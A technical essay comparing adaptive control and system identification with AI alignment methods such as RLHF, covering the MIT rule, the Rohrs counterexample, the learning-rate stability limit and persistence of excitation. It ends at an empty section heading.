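# What AI alignment has rediscovered from adaptive control and system identification

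## What do adaptive control and AI alignment have in common?

Adaptive control is the branch of engineering that designs controllers that learn about a system while operating it. It began with aircraft autopilots in the 1950s. System identification, a closely related field, studies how to estimate a model of a system from records of its inputs and outputs, and which records are informative enough to do this. AI alignment is a much younger field that aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. One of its main methods is to estimate what people want from their judgements and then train a model to act on that estimate.

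Broadly, adaptive control and AI alignment face the same problem. A machine acts on an estimate made from data, and its actions affect which data arrive next. Control engineers spent decades working out how such systems fail. Alignment researchers have since reported some failures in reward models and preference learning that sound very similar. Some of these may be rediscoveries of control theory, while others may only be described in similar words. Researchers disagree about how much control theory can offer alignment.

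### A cruise control that must learn the weight of the car

*Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) describes how a car's cruise control holds a constant speed despite disturbances, mainly changes in the slope of the road, by measuring the speed and adjusting the throttle. Control engineers call the car the *plant*, the system being controlled, whose behaviour is at least partly unknown. The device that sets the throttle is the *controller*, and the speed the driver has chosen is the *reference signal*. Because the measured speed affects the next throttle setting, which in turn affects the next speed, the system is a *closed loop*. A controller that replayed a fixed sequence of throttle settings regardless of the measured speed would run in open loop.

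Stability is a property of the whole loop. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to a target state. The loop is stable if a system that starts near the target stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the system also converges to the target. A car and a controller can form an unstable loop even when neither is faulty, as the example of the car's weight shows.

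To change the speed by a given amount, the controller must apply a force proportional to the mass. Suppose that it works in short steps and that the designer wants each step to remove 80 per cent of the remaining speed error. The controller calculates the force from an assumed mass $\hat m$, while the true mass is $m$. Leaving out air resistance and slope, the error $e$ changes from step $k$ to the next as

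$$e_{k+1} = \left(1 - 0.8\,\frac{\hat m}{m}\right) e_k .$$

If the designer assumed the right mass, each step multiplies the speed error by 0.2. If the designer assumed 9,000 kg and the vehicle weighs 25,000 kg, the factor is about 0.71, and the vehicle approaches its target speed slowly. If the designer assumed 25,000 kg and the vehicle weighs 9,000 kg, the factor is about −1.22. Each correction then overshoots the target by more than the previous error, and the speed swings more and more widely.

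The two masses are those of a truck without and with its load in a simulation by Vahidi, Stefanopoulou and Peng (2006), in *Adaptive model predictive control for co-ordination of compression and friction brakes*. Their controller, which has to hold 20 metres per second downhill, is much more refined than the rule above because it plans the braking one second ahead and respects the limits of the brakes. It still goes wrong in the same two ways. The response was sluggish when the mass was set too low, and when it was set too high the controller sent large commands and the speed oscillated. Vahidi and colleagues warn that a wide enough gap between the assumed and actual mass can make the loop unstable.

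An adaptive controller estimates the mass on the road instead. By Newton's second law, acceleration equals net force times $1/m$, so the task is one of fitting. The measured quantity that multiplies the unknown, here the force, is the *regressor*, which engineers usually write as $\phi$. The unknown is the parameter $\theta$, and the current value that the controller uses for it is the *parameter estimate* $\hat\theta$. With several unknowns, $\phi$ and $\theta$ become vectors. A truck on a hilly road has two, as Vahidi, Stefanopoulou and Peng show in *Recursive Least Squares with Forgetting for Online Estimation of Vehicle Mass*: one is $1/m$, and the other combines the slope with the rolling resistance of the tyres. After every measurement the algorithm predicts the acceleration $y_k$ from the old estimate and corrects the estimate in proportion to the miss:

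$$\hat\theta_k = \hat\theta_{k-1} + L_k\left(y_k - \phi_k^{\top}\hat\theta_{k-1}\right).$$

The gain $L_k$ sets the size of the correction. On data from a real truck driven on a motorway, the estimate came within 5 per cent of the true mass. The estimate was this accurate only if the driving varied enough, a requirement engineers call persistence of excitation, so the researchers often asked the driver to pulse the throttle and brakes.

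In a full adaptive loop, an *identifier* uses the plant's inputs and outputs to update the estimate. The controller then uses the new estimate to recompute its *control law*, the formula that turns measurements into commands. The commands change what the plant does, and its response gives the identifier new data. Most designs treat the current estimate as if it were the truth, a principle known as *certainty equivalence*. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) points out that estimating and controlling at the same time makes the loop strongly nonlinear, so an optimal solution usually can't be found. Most of the field therefore settled for a more modest goal, putting a stable loop first, accurate parameters second and optimal performance last.

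When Vahidi and colleagues added an identifier to their simulated truck, the accuracy of its mass estimate depended on the initial guess. If the guess was too high, the truck oscillated, which produced informative data, and the estimate came close to the true mass. If the guess was too low, the ride was smoother and the estimate never quite reached the true value, probably because the data weren't informative enough. The speed control still improved. The controller's behaviour therefore determined how good its data were, and the controller could work tolerably well with a wrong estimate.

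### From autopilots to robust adaptive control

Engineers first developed adaptive control for fast aircraft, which meet such varied flight conditions that a controller with fixed settings works well in only a small part of their range. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive control system in 1957 as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. The MIT rule, an early method for making such adjustments, followed a year later. In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (2018) calls this period "the brave era", in which engineers would "develop an idea, hack a system and fly it". He lists the crash of an X-15 research aircraft in November 1967 among the disasters.

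Theory caught up slowly. In the mid-1960s researchers began to derive their designs from Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that cannot increase while the system runs. By the early 1980s they had proved for large classes of adaptive loops that all signals stay bounded and the output follows its reference. These proofs assumed that the plant differed from the model only in its parameter values. In 1982 Rohrs and colleagues showed that designs with such proofs could fail when there were outside disturbances or *unmodelled dynamics*, meaning behaviour that no parameter setting of the model can reproduce. Much of the work of the 1980s went into making adaptive control robust, and the textbooks of the 1990s collected the results. By then computer scientists had developed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. Sutton and colleagues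 called it direct adaptive optimal control in the title of a 1992 article.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that somebody can write down, but no one has a formula for how helpful an answer is. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead estimates the reward from people's choices between answers. Developers start with a language model that already writes fluent text, and proceed in four steps.

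1. They collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one.
2. They fit a *reward model*, a learned function $\hat r(x, y)$ that scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual assumption is that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\hat r(x, y_1) - \hat r(x, y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a large gap means near certainty. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.
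3. They train the language model to score well. Reinforcement learning calls the rule that chooses actions a *policy*, and here the policy $\pi$ is the language model itself. Training adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x, y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. It grows as the distribution of the policy's answers moves away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before this step. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

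4. They repeat. The new policy writes answers unlike those that people have compared so far, so developers gather fresh comparisons and fit the reward model again.

This procedure resembles the adaptive loop. The comparisons and reward model serve as the identifier, and policy training recomputes the control law. That training also follows certainty equivalence, since it treats $\hat r$ as though it were what people want, though the KL penalty restrains the optimization. Vernade and colleagues match more terms for reinforcement learning in general: a policy is a controller, a reward is a cost with its sign reversed, and exploration (deliberately trying uncertain actions) plays much the same role as excitation. But a developer who skips the fourth step, collecting comparisons and training only once, has done one round of identification and one of control design without closing the loop through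 the human raters. Results about how adaptive loops behave over many rounds then hardly apply.

The match is also loose in other places, most of all in what is unknown. The designer of a cruise control knows the objective, which is to hold a set speed, but lacks a fact about the plant, such as the truck's mass. In RLHF, the developer can inspect every weight of the language model but doesn't know the objective, which is human preference. The researchers near San Diego knew the truck's mass at each stage of their tests, so "within 5 per cent" could be checked against a true value. Preferences differ between people and shift with the way a question is put, and no instrument can measure them as a weighbridge measures a truck.

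A cruise control also has a speedometer, which measures the actual speed even when the estimate of the car's mass is wrong. Policy training has no such independent measurement. The reward model defines the target and is also used to score the result, so an error in it does not show up in the score. Only new human judgements can reveal it. This difference seems easy to overlook because both fields plot a curve that improves with training.

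The two also differ in what they adjust. An adaptive cruise control changes a few numbers in a formula that an engineer chose, whereas RLHF changes the language model itself, which may have many billions of weights. Vernade and colleagues attribute much of the cultural difference between the fields to where they developed. Reinforcement learning developed in simulators, which allow millions of attempts and often impose no safety constraints, while control engineers worked on physical plants, where stability came first and optimality was often a luxury. RLHF usually takes place before release, so a developer can discard a bad policy, which isn't possible when a cruise control is adapting on a truck halfway down a hill.

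### Grades of correspondence

Some resemblances between the two fields are closer than others, so it helps to grade them. A resemblance is a *shared theorem* if the same mathematics, including its assumptions, applies in both fields. It is a *shared mechanism* if the same causal process occurs in both but no theorem carries over, and an *analogy* if only the descriptions are similar.

Adaptive control and AI alignment share the mathematics of updating parameters. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) compares the basic update of adaptive control with gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. For a model that is linear in its parameters and a squared error, both move the estimate against the product of regressor and error, $\phi e$. Control engineers often write this rule in continuous time,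 while machine learning researchers write it in discrete steps. The runaway truck also has an exact counterpart in gradient descent. On a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent with step size $\gamma$ multiplies the error by $1 - \gamma\lambda$ at every step, so if $\gamma\lambda$ exceeds 2, the error grows and changes sign each time.

A learner's influence on its own data looks more like a shared mechanism. A smooth ride gave the truck's identifier too little information, and in repeated RLHF the policy's answers determine what people compare. The causal path is the same, although no theorem about trucks covers a large language model. The phrase "reference model", by contrast, is barely an analogy. In adaptive control it means the ideal response that the plant should follow, while in RLHF it means the old model from which the KL penalty measures distance.

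A later finding should count as a rediscovery only if it shares the failure, the condition that causes it and the remedy with the earlier one. A matching symptom is weak evidence, because feedback loops can oscillate or diverge for many reasons, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) examines adaptive control's own failures in this way. They include the unpredictable failure of the MIT rule and *bursting*, a sudden, temporary instability after long good behaviour. He says engineers need explanations as well as remedies before they can have confidence in the technology.

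Gaudio and colleagues compare adaptive control with machine learning broadly, mostly regression and classification, and the parallels they draw have no particular connection with human preferences. Too large a step size will ruin the training of an image classifier as easily as that of a reward model. If that is a rediscovery, it belongs to neural network training in general. A finding about alignment has to involve the gap between what a system optimises and what people want. *Reward overoptimisation*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls, is such a finding because it can only happen where a learned score stands in for human judgement.

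## Why did early adaptive controllers become unstable?

Early adaptive controllers tended to become unstable for one of two reasons. Some changed their parameters faster than the plant could show the effect of the changes. Others had stability proofs that assumed a more accurate model of the plant than engineers ever have. Training a neural network with too high a learning rate resembles changing the parameters too fast, and the mathematics is partly the same.

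### The MIT rule

Whitaker and colleagues introduced the MIT rule in 1958 for controllers that contain a reference model of the ideal response. The controller compares the plant's output $y$ with the reference model's output $y_m$ and tries to shrink the error $e = y - y_m$. Suppose that $\theta$ is an adjustable parameter of the controller, and take the squared error $J = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2$ as the quantity to reduce. The MIT rule is gradient descent on $J$:

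$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\gamma\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} = -\gamma\, e\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial\theta}.$$

The *adaptation gain* $\gamma$ sets how fast $\theta$ moves. The last factor, the sensitivity of the error to the parameter, usually depends on the unknown plant, so engineers have to approximate it. In lectures from 2020, Åström shows how they replace the plant's unknown values with the reference model's known ones. The derivation also treats $\theta$ as constant when calculating the sensitivity, even though the rule continually changes $\theta$.

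Anderson gives a simple case in which this goes wrong. Engineers know how the plant responds over time but not how strongly, so the controller multiplies the command $u$ by $\theta$ and must adjust $\theta$ to the right value, $\theta^0$. The plant's transfer function is $1/(s^2 + as + b)$, so its output $y$ satisfies $\ddot y + a\dot y + by = \theta u$. The sensitivity is proportional to $y_m$, and absorbing the constant into $\gamma$ gives the rule $d\theta/dt = -\gamma\, y_m e$.

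Now hold the command at a constant value $R$. The reference model settles at $y_m = \theta^0 R/b$, and the error obeys $\ddot e + a\dot e + be = (\theta - \theta^0)R$. Differentiating once and inserting the MIT rule gives

$$\dddot e + a\ddot e + b\dot e + \mu R^2 e = 0, \qquad \mu = \gamma\theta^0/b .$$

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test for equations of this kind, the error dies away only if $\mu R^2 < ab$, where $\mu$ is the combined gain and $R$ is the amplitude of the command. The loop is unstable when $\mu R^2$ exceeds $ab$.

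With $a = b = 1$ and $\mu = 0.5$, a command of amplitude 1 gives $\mu R^2 = 0.5$. The loop is stable, and the oscillation in the error shrinks to about 28 per cent of its size with each cycle. With the same plant, rule and gain, a command of amplitude 2 gives $\mu R^2 = 2$, and the oscillation grows by a factor of about 2.5 with each cycle. The amplitude is squared because a larger command increases both the error and the $y_m$ that multiplies it. A controller could therefore be stable in a test with small commands and diverge when a pilot gave larger ones.

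The plant takes time to respond to a change in $\theta$, so the error does not change at once. If the rule keeps changing $\theta$ in the meantime, $\theta$ overshoots, then overshoots again on the way back. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe this cause more generally as a phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. The X-15 crash of 1967 had a different cause. That aircraft used a Honeywell design rather than the MIT system, which was planned for an F-101A fighter. The Honeywell design adjusted its gain by separate logic, and Åström attributes the crash to that logic reacting too slowly.

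### Slow adaptation and averaging

The obvious remedy is to adapt slowly. In Anderson's example with a command of amplitude 0.2, $\mu R^2$ is 0.02, so the parameter takes about 50 units of time to close most of its gap, while the plant's oscillations die down in about 2. Engineers call this a *separation of time scales*. The plant settles before the parameter moves noticeably, so treating $\theta$ as a constant introduces little error.

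*Averaging theory* turns this into a method of calculation. The exact equations are complicated. In a 1989 paper, Åström counts ten coupled equations for a second-order plant with four unknown parameters, even with a simple gradient rule. Averaging removes the fast signals in two steps. Engineers hold the parameters fixed and calculate how the signals would then behave, which is ordinary linear analysis. They then average the product in the adaptation rule over time and let the parameters follow the average:

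$$\frac{d\bar\theta}{dt} = -\gamma\,\operatorname{avg}\{\,y_m(t)\,e(t,\bar\theta)\,\}.$$

The approximation reduces ten equations to four. The theorems that justify it require a small adaptation gain, though Åström reports that the approximation is often good for large gains too.

Averaging also shows where the parameter will end up, which may be the wrong value. This mattered for the designs that replaced the MIT rule.

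### A proof that depended on the model

For the unknown gain, the Lyapunov designs of the 1960s led to a new rule:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\gamma\, u\, e .$$

It multiplies the error by the command $u$ where the MIT rule uses the model output $y_m$. Suppose that the plant really is first-order, with dynamics $a/(s+a)$, so that $\dot e = -ae + a(\theta - \theta^0)u$. Consider the Lyapunov function

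$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \frac{a}{2\gamma}(\theta - \theta^0)^2 .$$

In the derivative of $V$, the term $a(\theta - \theta^0)ue$ from the error equation cancels with an equal and opposite term from the adaptation rule, leaving $\dot V = -ae^2$. $V$ therefore never increases, so the error and the parameter stay bounded for any adaptation gain. By this standard the new rule is better than the MIT rule, which is stable only for some gains and commands.

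The guarantee of boundedness means only that some finite limit exists. Anderson points out that a theorem of this kind may still permit a current of a megaampere in a 10-watt motor. In the proof above, the limit on the error depends on how wrong $\theta$ was at the start, which nobody knows, and the limit grows as the adaptation gain gets smaller.

The cancellation also requires the error to respond to $u$ exactly as in the first-order equation. Åström tested a case where it doesn't, using the reference model $1/(s+1)$ and a plant with one extra mode 16 times as fast. The correct value of $\theta$ was 1.0. With a sinusoidal command at 3.9 radians per second, $\theta$ settled at 1.059 under the MIT rule and at 21.5 under the rule with the stability proof. At 4.1 radians per second, $\theta$ settled at 1.066 under the MIT rule, and the other rule was unstable.

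The reversal happens because the two rules multiply the error by different signals. At a frequency of 4, the plant's output lags the command by a quarter of a cycle, and a sinusoid has zero average correlation with a copy of itself shifted by that amount. A rule that multiplies the error by the command therefore gets no usable information about the plant's gain at that frequency, and above it the correlation has the wrong sign. The MIT rule multiplies the error by the model's output, which already has most of the plant's lag. The rule that is better in theory did much worse in this test because of a mode that many engineers would have left out of their model.

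### The Rohrs counterexample

Charles Rohrs, who was finishing a doctorate at MIT in 1982, made the problem famous. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a published adaptive controller on the plant

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The controller's stability proof covers a first-order plant such as $2/(s+1)$. The other factor, the unmodelled dynamics, looks harmless because it is well damped and its motions die out about 15 times as fast as those of the modelled part. The controller sends the plant the signal $k_r r + k_y y$, where $r$ is the command and $y$ is the measured output, and adapts both $k_r$ and $k_y$. Every run started from values of $k_r$ and $k_y$ at which the loop was stable.

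| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | unstable |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | none | no instability seen |
| $2.0$ | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | unstable |
| $2.0$ | $0.5\sin 8t$ | slow drift of $k_y$, then unstable |
| $0$ | constant $3.0$ | slow drift of $k_y$, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's response lags by half a cycle. Corrections then add to the error, so the feedback reinforces the oscillation it should suppress. Designers could perhaps keep such frequencies out of the command.

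The slow drift is harder to avoid. The adaptation rule changes $k_y$ in proportion to the measured output times the error. A disturbance appears in both, so their product contains its square, and the average of a square is never negative. $k_y$ therefore keeps moving in one direction, even while the output looks settled. For this plant, $k_y$ started at −0.65, and by the Routh–Hurwitz criterion the loop is unstable once $k_y$ falls below about −17. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. Halving that remaining disturbance makes the loop last four times as long, but the loop still fails if the disturbance persists.

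Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues traced both failures to the step that multiplies the error by a signal and integrates the result. This step has infinite gain, in the sense that a steady oscillation going in can produce an output that grows without limit. Since real plants always have unmodelled dynamics and disturbances, such as the 60-hertz hum of mains electricity, they concluded in a 1983 report that adaptive algorithms couldn't be used with confidence because instability could "result with high probability". The journal version, which has the same title, limits this conclusion to the algorithms as published and allows their use where a backup controller can take over.

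In a reply printed directly after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Åström accepted the simulations but thought that infinite gain was only part of the explanation. In his view the command carried too little information, because a constant command can determine only one parameter and the controller was adapting two. For this plant, every pair with $k_r + k_y = 0.5$ produces the right steady output. The starting values lie almost on that line, and so does the pair $k_r = 17.5$, $k_y = -17$, where the loop is about to become unstable. The steady error is the same all along the line, so even a small disturbance can push the parameters along it. Åström's remedy was a command that varies enough to determine both parameters, at a frequency low enough to avoid exciting the unmodelled dynamics. If the data are poor, the controller should add a test signal or stop adapting. Anderson similarly attributes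 the failures to poor excitation or to exciting the unmodelled dynamics, and says that the counterexample "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms".

I think each side was right about a different part of this, and that the reply does not fully answer the strongest point for Rohrs.

An operator can choose the command but not the disturbances. The command at 16.1 radians per second counts as informative by the usual measure, yet it destabilised the loop. Excitation helps only if it lies at low frequencies and outweighs the disturbance. Åström was right that the failures had a specific cause that engineers could monitor, so they did not show that adaptation itself was unsound. By 1989 he could cite more than 4,000 dialysis systems running on an adaptive controller. The two sides had already published together in June 1985. In *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*,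 Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) set out to explain why adaptive controllers are robust in some practical situations and may fail in others. Other researchers changed the adaptation rules to limit drift.

### The learning-rate threshold in neural networks

Gradient descent has the same stability limit as the runaway truck. Each step on a quadratic loss multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \gamma\lambda$, where $\gamma$ is now the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the curvature, so training diverges if $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\gamma$. With many parameters, the curvature differs from one direction to another, and training diverges if the largest curvature, which researchers call the *sharpness*, exceeds this limit.

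For a linear model with one parameter and regressor $\phi$, the curvature of the squared error is $\phi^2$, and the condition for instability becomes $\gamma\phi^2 > 2$. As in Anderson's example, the left side is a gain times a squared input. The MIT rule adjusts the parameter continuously, but the plant delays the effect of each adjustment. In gradient descent, a step takes effect immediately, but no correction is possible until the next step.

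In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that real networks, whose losses are not quadratic, behave differently at the limit. When they trained networks with gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, the sharpness typically rose to about $2/\gamma$ and then hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They called this the *edge of stability*, and according to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), they documented it across architectures, datasets and loss functions.

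Later work has mostly tried to explain why training does not diverge. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) attributes this to a self-stabilising mechanism that a quadratic loss lacks. Damian and colleagues worked out the mechanism in 2023, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) summarises it and extends it to training on random batches. Once the sharpness passes $2/\gamma$, the parameters oscillate more and more widely along the sharpest direction. Because the curvature varies with the parameters, wide oscillations push them towards flatter regions. The sharpness then drops below $2/\gamma$ and the oscillations shrink.

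*The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) gives a one-parameter example. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, with a minimum at $x = 1$ where the curvature is 2, so the learning rate limit there is 1. At a rate of 1.1, gradient descent ends up alternating between $x \approx 0.81$ and $x \approx 1.12$ instead of converging or diverging. The curvatures at these points are about 0.99 and 2.74, on either side of the curvature limit of 1.82 for this rate. A small deviation doubles at the sharper point but shrinks to about 9 per cent of its size at the flatter one, so the alternation is stable.

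Knowing that a model is incomplete does not tell us whether the real system will be more or less stable than the model predicts. In the Rohrs simulations, the parts of the plant that the simple model left out caused instability where the model had predicted stability. Here, the quadratic model predicts a divergence that is prevented by the parts it leaves out.

The value of the limit also depends on the training method. *The Road Taken* (2026) trained a network on a standard image dataset with several optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates. The theoretical limits are exact for quadratic losses, but the real networks deviated from them systematically, by amounts that depended on the optimiser. A recalibrated measure removed most of the differences. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) treats the optimiser as a filter and corrects the limit with a *root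 locus*, a plot control engineers use to show how a loop's modes change as its gain rises. Rohrs and colleagues used the same type of plot in 1981 to show how unmodelled dynamics could destabilise an adaptive loop. The 2026 paper borrowed the root locus openly, so this isn't a rediscovery.

### One spike in the learning rate

Reinforcement learning is closer to adaptive control than ordinary network training is, because the policy's actions determine its next data. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) disturbed reinforcement learning runs to see whether they would recover. One test compared three algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, on HalfCheetah-v3, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running. The three had reached similar returns before the disturbance. Thirty per cent of the way through training,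 the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold for ten steps. PPO collapsed and did not recover, while SAC and TD3 kept learning.

The $2/\gamma$ limit explains only part of PPO's collapse. Suppose that $\gamma\lambda$ is normally 0.5, so that each step halves the distance from the minimum. During the spike it rises to 5, and each step multiplies the distance by −4. After ten such steps the distance has grown about a million times, but on a quadratic loss, twenty normal steps would reverse that growth. The theory therefore predicts a quick recovery, so something else must have made the collapse permanent.

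One possible explanation is that the policy affects the data it learns from. PPO learns from what its current policy does, so a ruined policy keeps collecting poor data. SAC and TD3 also learn from a store of up to a million past experiences, most of which would predate the spike. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They think randomness in the policy protects training, and SAC rewards that randomness. But TD3 also survived, and their settings list no such reward for it.

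The comparison has other limits. Zhang and colleagues list 2,400 disturbed reinforcement learning runs but do not state how many produced the HalfCheetah result. Training often recovered from early disturbances, while late ones frequently caused permanent collapse. SAC and TD3 were not sturdier in every respect, since both were more sensitive than PPO to corrupted rewards. The experiment does show that systems with similar returns can have very different margins of stability, much as Anderson's controller looks sound until the command doubles.

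These correspondences differ in strength. The $2/\gamma$ limit is a shared theorem, because the same calculation applies to gradient descent and to an adaptive identifier that fits a linear model in discrete steps. The instability of the MIT rule is a shared mechanism, since both systems overcorrect before their last correction has taken effect, but the MIT rule's limit also depends on the plant. PPO's collapse is only an analogy until someone isolates its cause. Zhang and colleagues cite a standard textbook on nonlinear systems but no work on adaptive control. This is consistent with their having missed that literature, but it doesn't show that the literature contained their result. All of these findings concern training in general. HalfCheetah's reward is a formula that a programmer wrote, and the collapse would have happened even if that formula had captured exactly what people wanted.

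## When do data reveal a system's parameters?

Data reveal a system's parameters if the inputs vary enough that any wrong estimate produces a visible error. Åström based his reply to Rohrs on this requirement, called *persistence of excitation*. Research on learning from human preferences has a related requirement, *coverage*, which concerns the answers that people have compared. Both requirements concern what the data leave undetermined, but they guarantee different things.

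### Persistence of excitation

Suppose that each measurement is the product of the regressor and the unknown parameters, $y(t) = \phi(t)^{\top}\theta$. If the estimate is off by $\tilde\theta = \hat\theta - \theta$, the prediction is off by $\phi(t)^{\top}\tilde\theta$. This is zero whenever $\tilde\theta$ is perpendicular to $\phi(t)$, so a single measurement can't expose such an error. The regressor is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers $T$ and $\alpha$ such that

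$$\int_t^{t+T} \phi(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)^{\top}\,d\tau \;\ge\; \alpha I \qquad \text{for all } t \ge t_0 .$$

Here $t_0$ is the time at which the record begins, $T$ is the length of a time window, $\tau$ runs through the window, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $\phi\phi^{\top}$ is a square matrix with one row and column for each unknown. The inequality means that the smallest eigenvalue of the integrated matrix is at least $\alpha$, so the integral of $(\phi^{\top}w)^2$ over the window is at least $\alpha$ for every vector $w$ of length 1. An estimate that is wrong by one unit in any direction therefore produces squared prediction errors that integrate to at least $\alpha$ over every window.

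At any one instant the matrix has rank one, which means that it carries information about a single direction. With two unknowns and $\phi = (1, 0)$, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the measurement contains nothing about the second unknown. If the regressor is $(0, 1)$ a moment later, the two matrices add up to the identity, which has full rank. The window lets the regressor point in enough different directions.

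### One plant, two inputs

The first-order plant

$$\frac{dy}{dt} + c\,y = b\,u$$

has an input $u$, an output $y$ and two unknown coefficients, $b$ and $c$. Written as a regression, it is $dy/dt = \phi^{\top}\theta$ with $\phi = (u, -y)$ and $\theta = (b, c)$. Let the true values be $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, as in the modelled part of the plant that Rohrs used.

With a constant input of 1, the output settles at $b/c = 2$, and the regressor then stays at $(1, -2)$. A plant with $b = 4$ and $c = 2$ would settle at the same output. The settled data determine the ratio $b/c$ but not the two coefficients, because multiplying both by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. An engineer could tell the two plants apart during the initial rise, when the second plant's output rises twice as fast, but persistence requires such information in every window.

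Now let the input be $\sin t$. The output becomes a sinusoid with amplitude $A = b/\sqrt{c^2+1}$, and it lags the input by an angle $\delta$ with $\tan\delta = 1/c$. The true plant has an amplitude of 1.41 and a lag of 45 degrees, while the plant with both coefficients doubled has 1.79 and 27 degrees. An engineer who measures $A$ and $\delta$ can find $c$ from the lag and then $b$ from the amplitude. Over one cycle the smallest eigenvalue of the integrated matrix is about 1.2, so the condition holds with $T = 2\pi$ and $\alpha = 1.2$.

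Sometimes the condition barely holds. If the input oscillates ten times more slowly, the output almost keeps up with it, and the data resemble those from a series of constant inputs. The smallest eigenvalue, averaged over time, falls to about a fiftieth of its previous value. In principle the data still determine both coefficients, but a little measurement noise would make it hard to estimate them separately.

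### How many frequencies are enough?

Control engineers usually trace the condition to Åström and Bohlin's *Numerical Identification of Linear Dynamic Systems from Normal Operating Records* (1966). Åström and Bohlin presented it at a symposium in September 1965. Gevers, in *A Personal View on the Development of System Identification*, counts it as one of two landmark papers from which the field's main streams of research developed.

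In 1977 several researchers proved that the estimates in an adaptive loop converge exponentially if the regressor is persistently exciting. This condition was hard to use because the regressor contains signals from inside the loop, which nobody can choose directly. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control* (Boyd and Sastry, 1986) replaced it with a condition on the command, which is set by the engineer. For a standard type of adaptive controller with $N$ unknown parameters, the parameter errors converge to zero unless the command's spectrum consists of fewer than $N$ lines.

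A constant input contributes one spectral line, at frequency zero, and a sinusoid contributes two, at a positive and a negative frequency. One sinusoid is therefore enough to identify two unknown parameters, and a sinusoid plus a constant is enough to identify three. The standard controller for a plant of order $n$ has $2n$ adjustable parameters, so it needs $n$ sinusoids. Random noise with a continuous spectrum is enough to identify any number of parameters.

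The proof resembles the argument about instants and windows. Each spectral line contributes a matrix of rank one, so fewer than $N$ can't add up to a matrix of rank $N$. The other half of the proof uses the fact that a polynomial of degree less than $N$ that is zero at $N$ different points must be zero everywhere. If the loop matches its reference model at enough frequencies, it must therefore match at every frequency.

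If the command has only $k < N$ spectral lines, the estimates approach a set of dimension $N - k$, which contains all the parameter values for which the loop matches the reference model at the command's frequencies. The estimates need not settle at any point in the set. For a constant command and two parameters, the set is a line, such as $k_r + k_y = 0.5$ in Åström's analysis of the Rohrs simulations.

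### How fast do the estimates converge?

Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, give a proof with an explicit rate. They take the gradient rule, under which the parameter error follows $d\tilde\theta/dt = -\phi\phi^{\top}\tilde\theta$. If the regressor is persistently exciting and its length never exceeds $\phi_{\max}$, then after each window

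$$\|\tilde\theta(t+T)\|^2 \;\le\; \left(1 - \frac{2\alpha^2}{\phi_{\max}^2\,T\,(1+\phi_{\max}^2 T)^2}\right)\|\tilde\theta(t)\|^2 .$$

The error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per window, whatever its initial size. This lower bound is very loose. For the plant above with the input $\sin t$, the formula guarantees a reduction of only 0.03 per cent per cycle, whereas numerical integration gives about 70 per cent. Like most such theorems, this one also assumes that the model has the right form and that the measurements contain no noise.

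The theorem takes the regressor as given, but in an adaptive loop the regressor depends on what the controller does. A rich command still makes the estimates converge from any starting point, but no single exponential rate holds for all starting points. Jenkins and colleagues say the literature had made this mistake countless times. In their example, the controller starts with a parameter error that makes its feedback far too strong. The feedback holds the plant's state close to zero, and because the adaptation rule multiplies by that state, adaptation almost stops. Larger initial errors make learning slower. Robustness also suffers, because a rich command alone no longer guarantees that the signals stay bounded under disturbances.

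### Good tracking with wrong parameters

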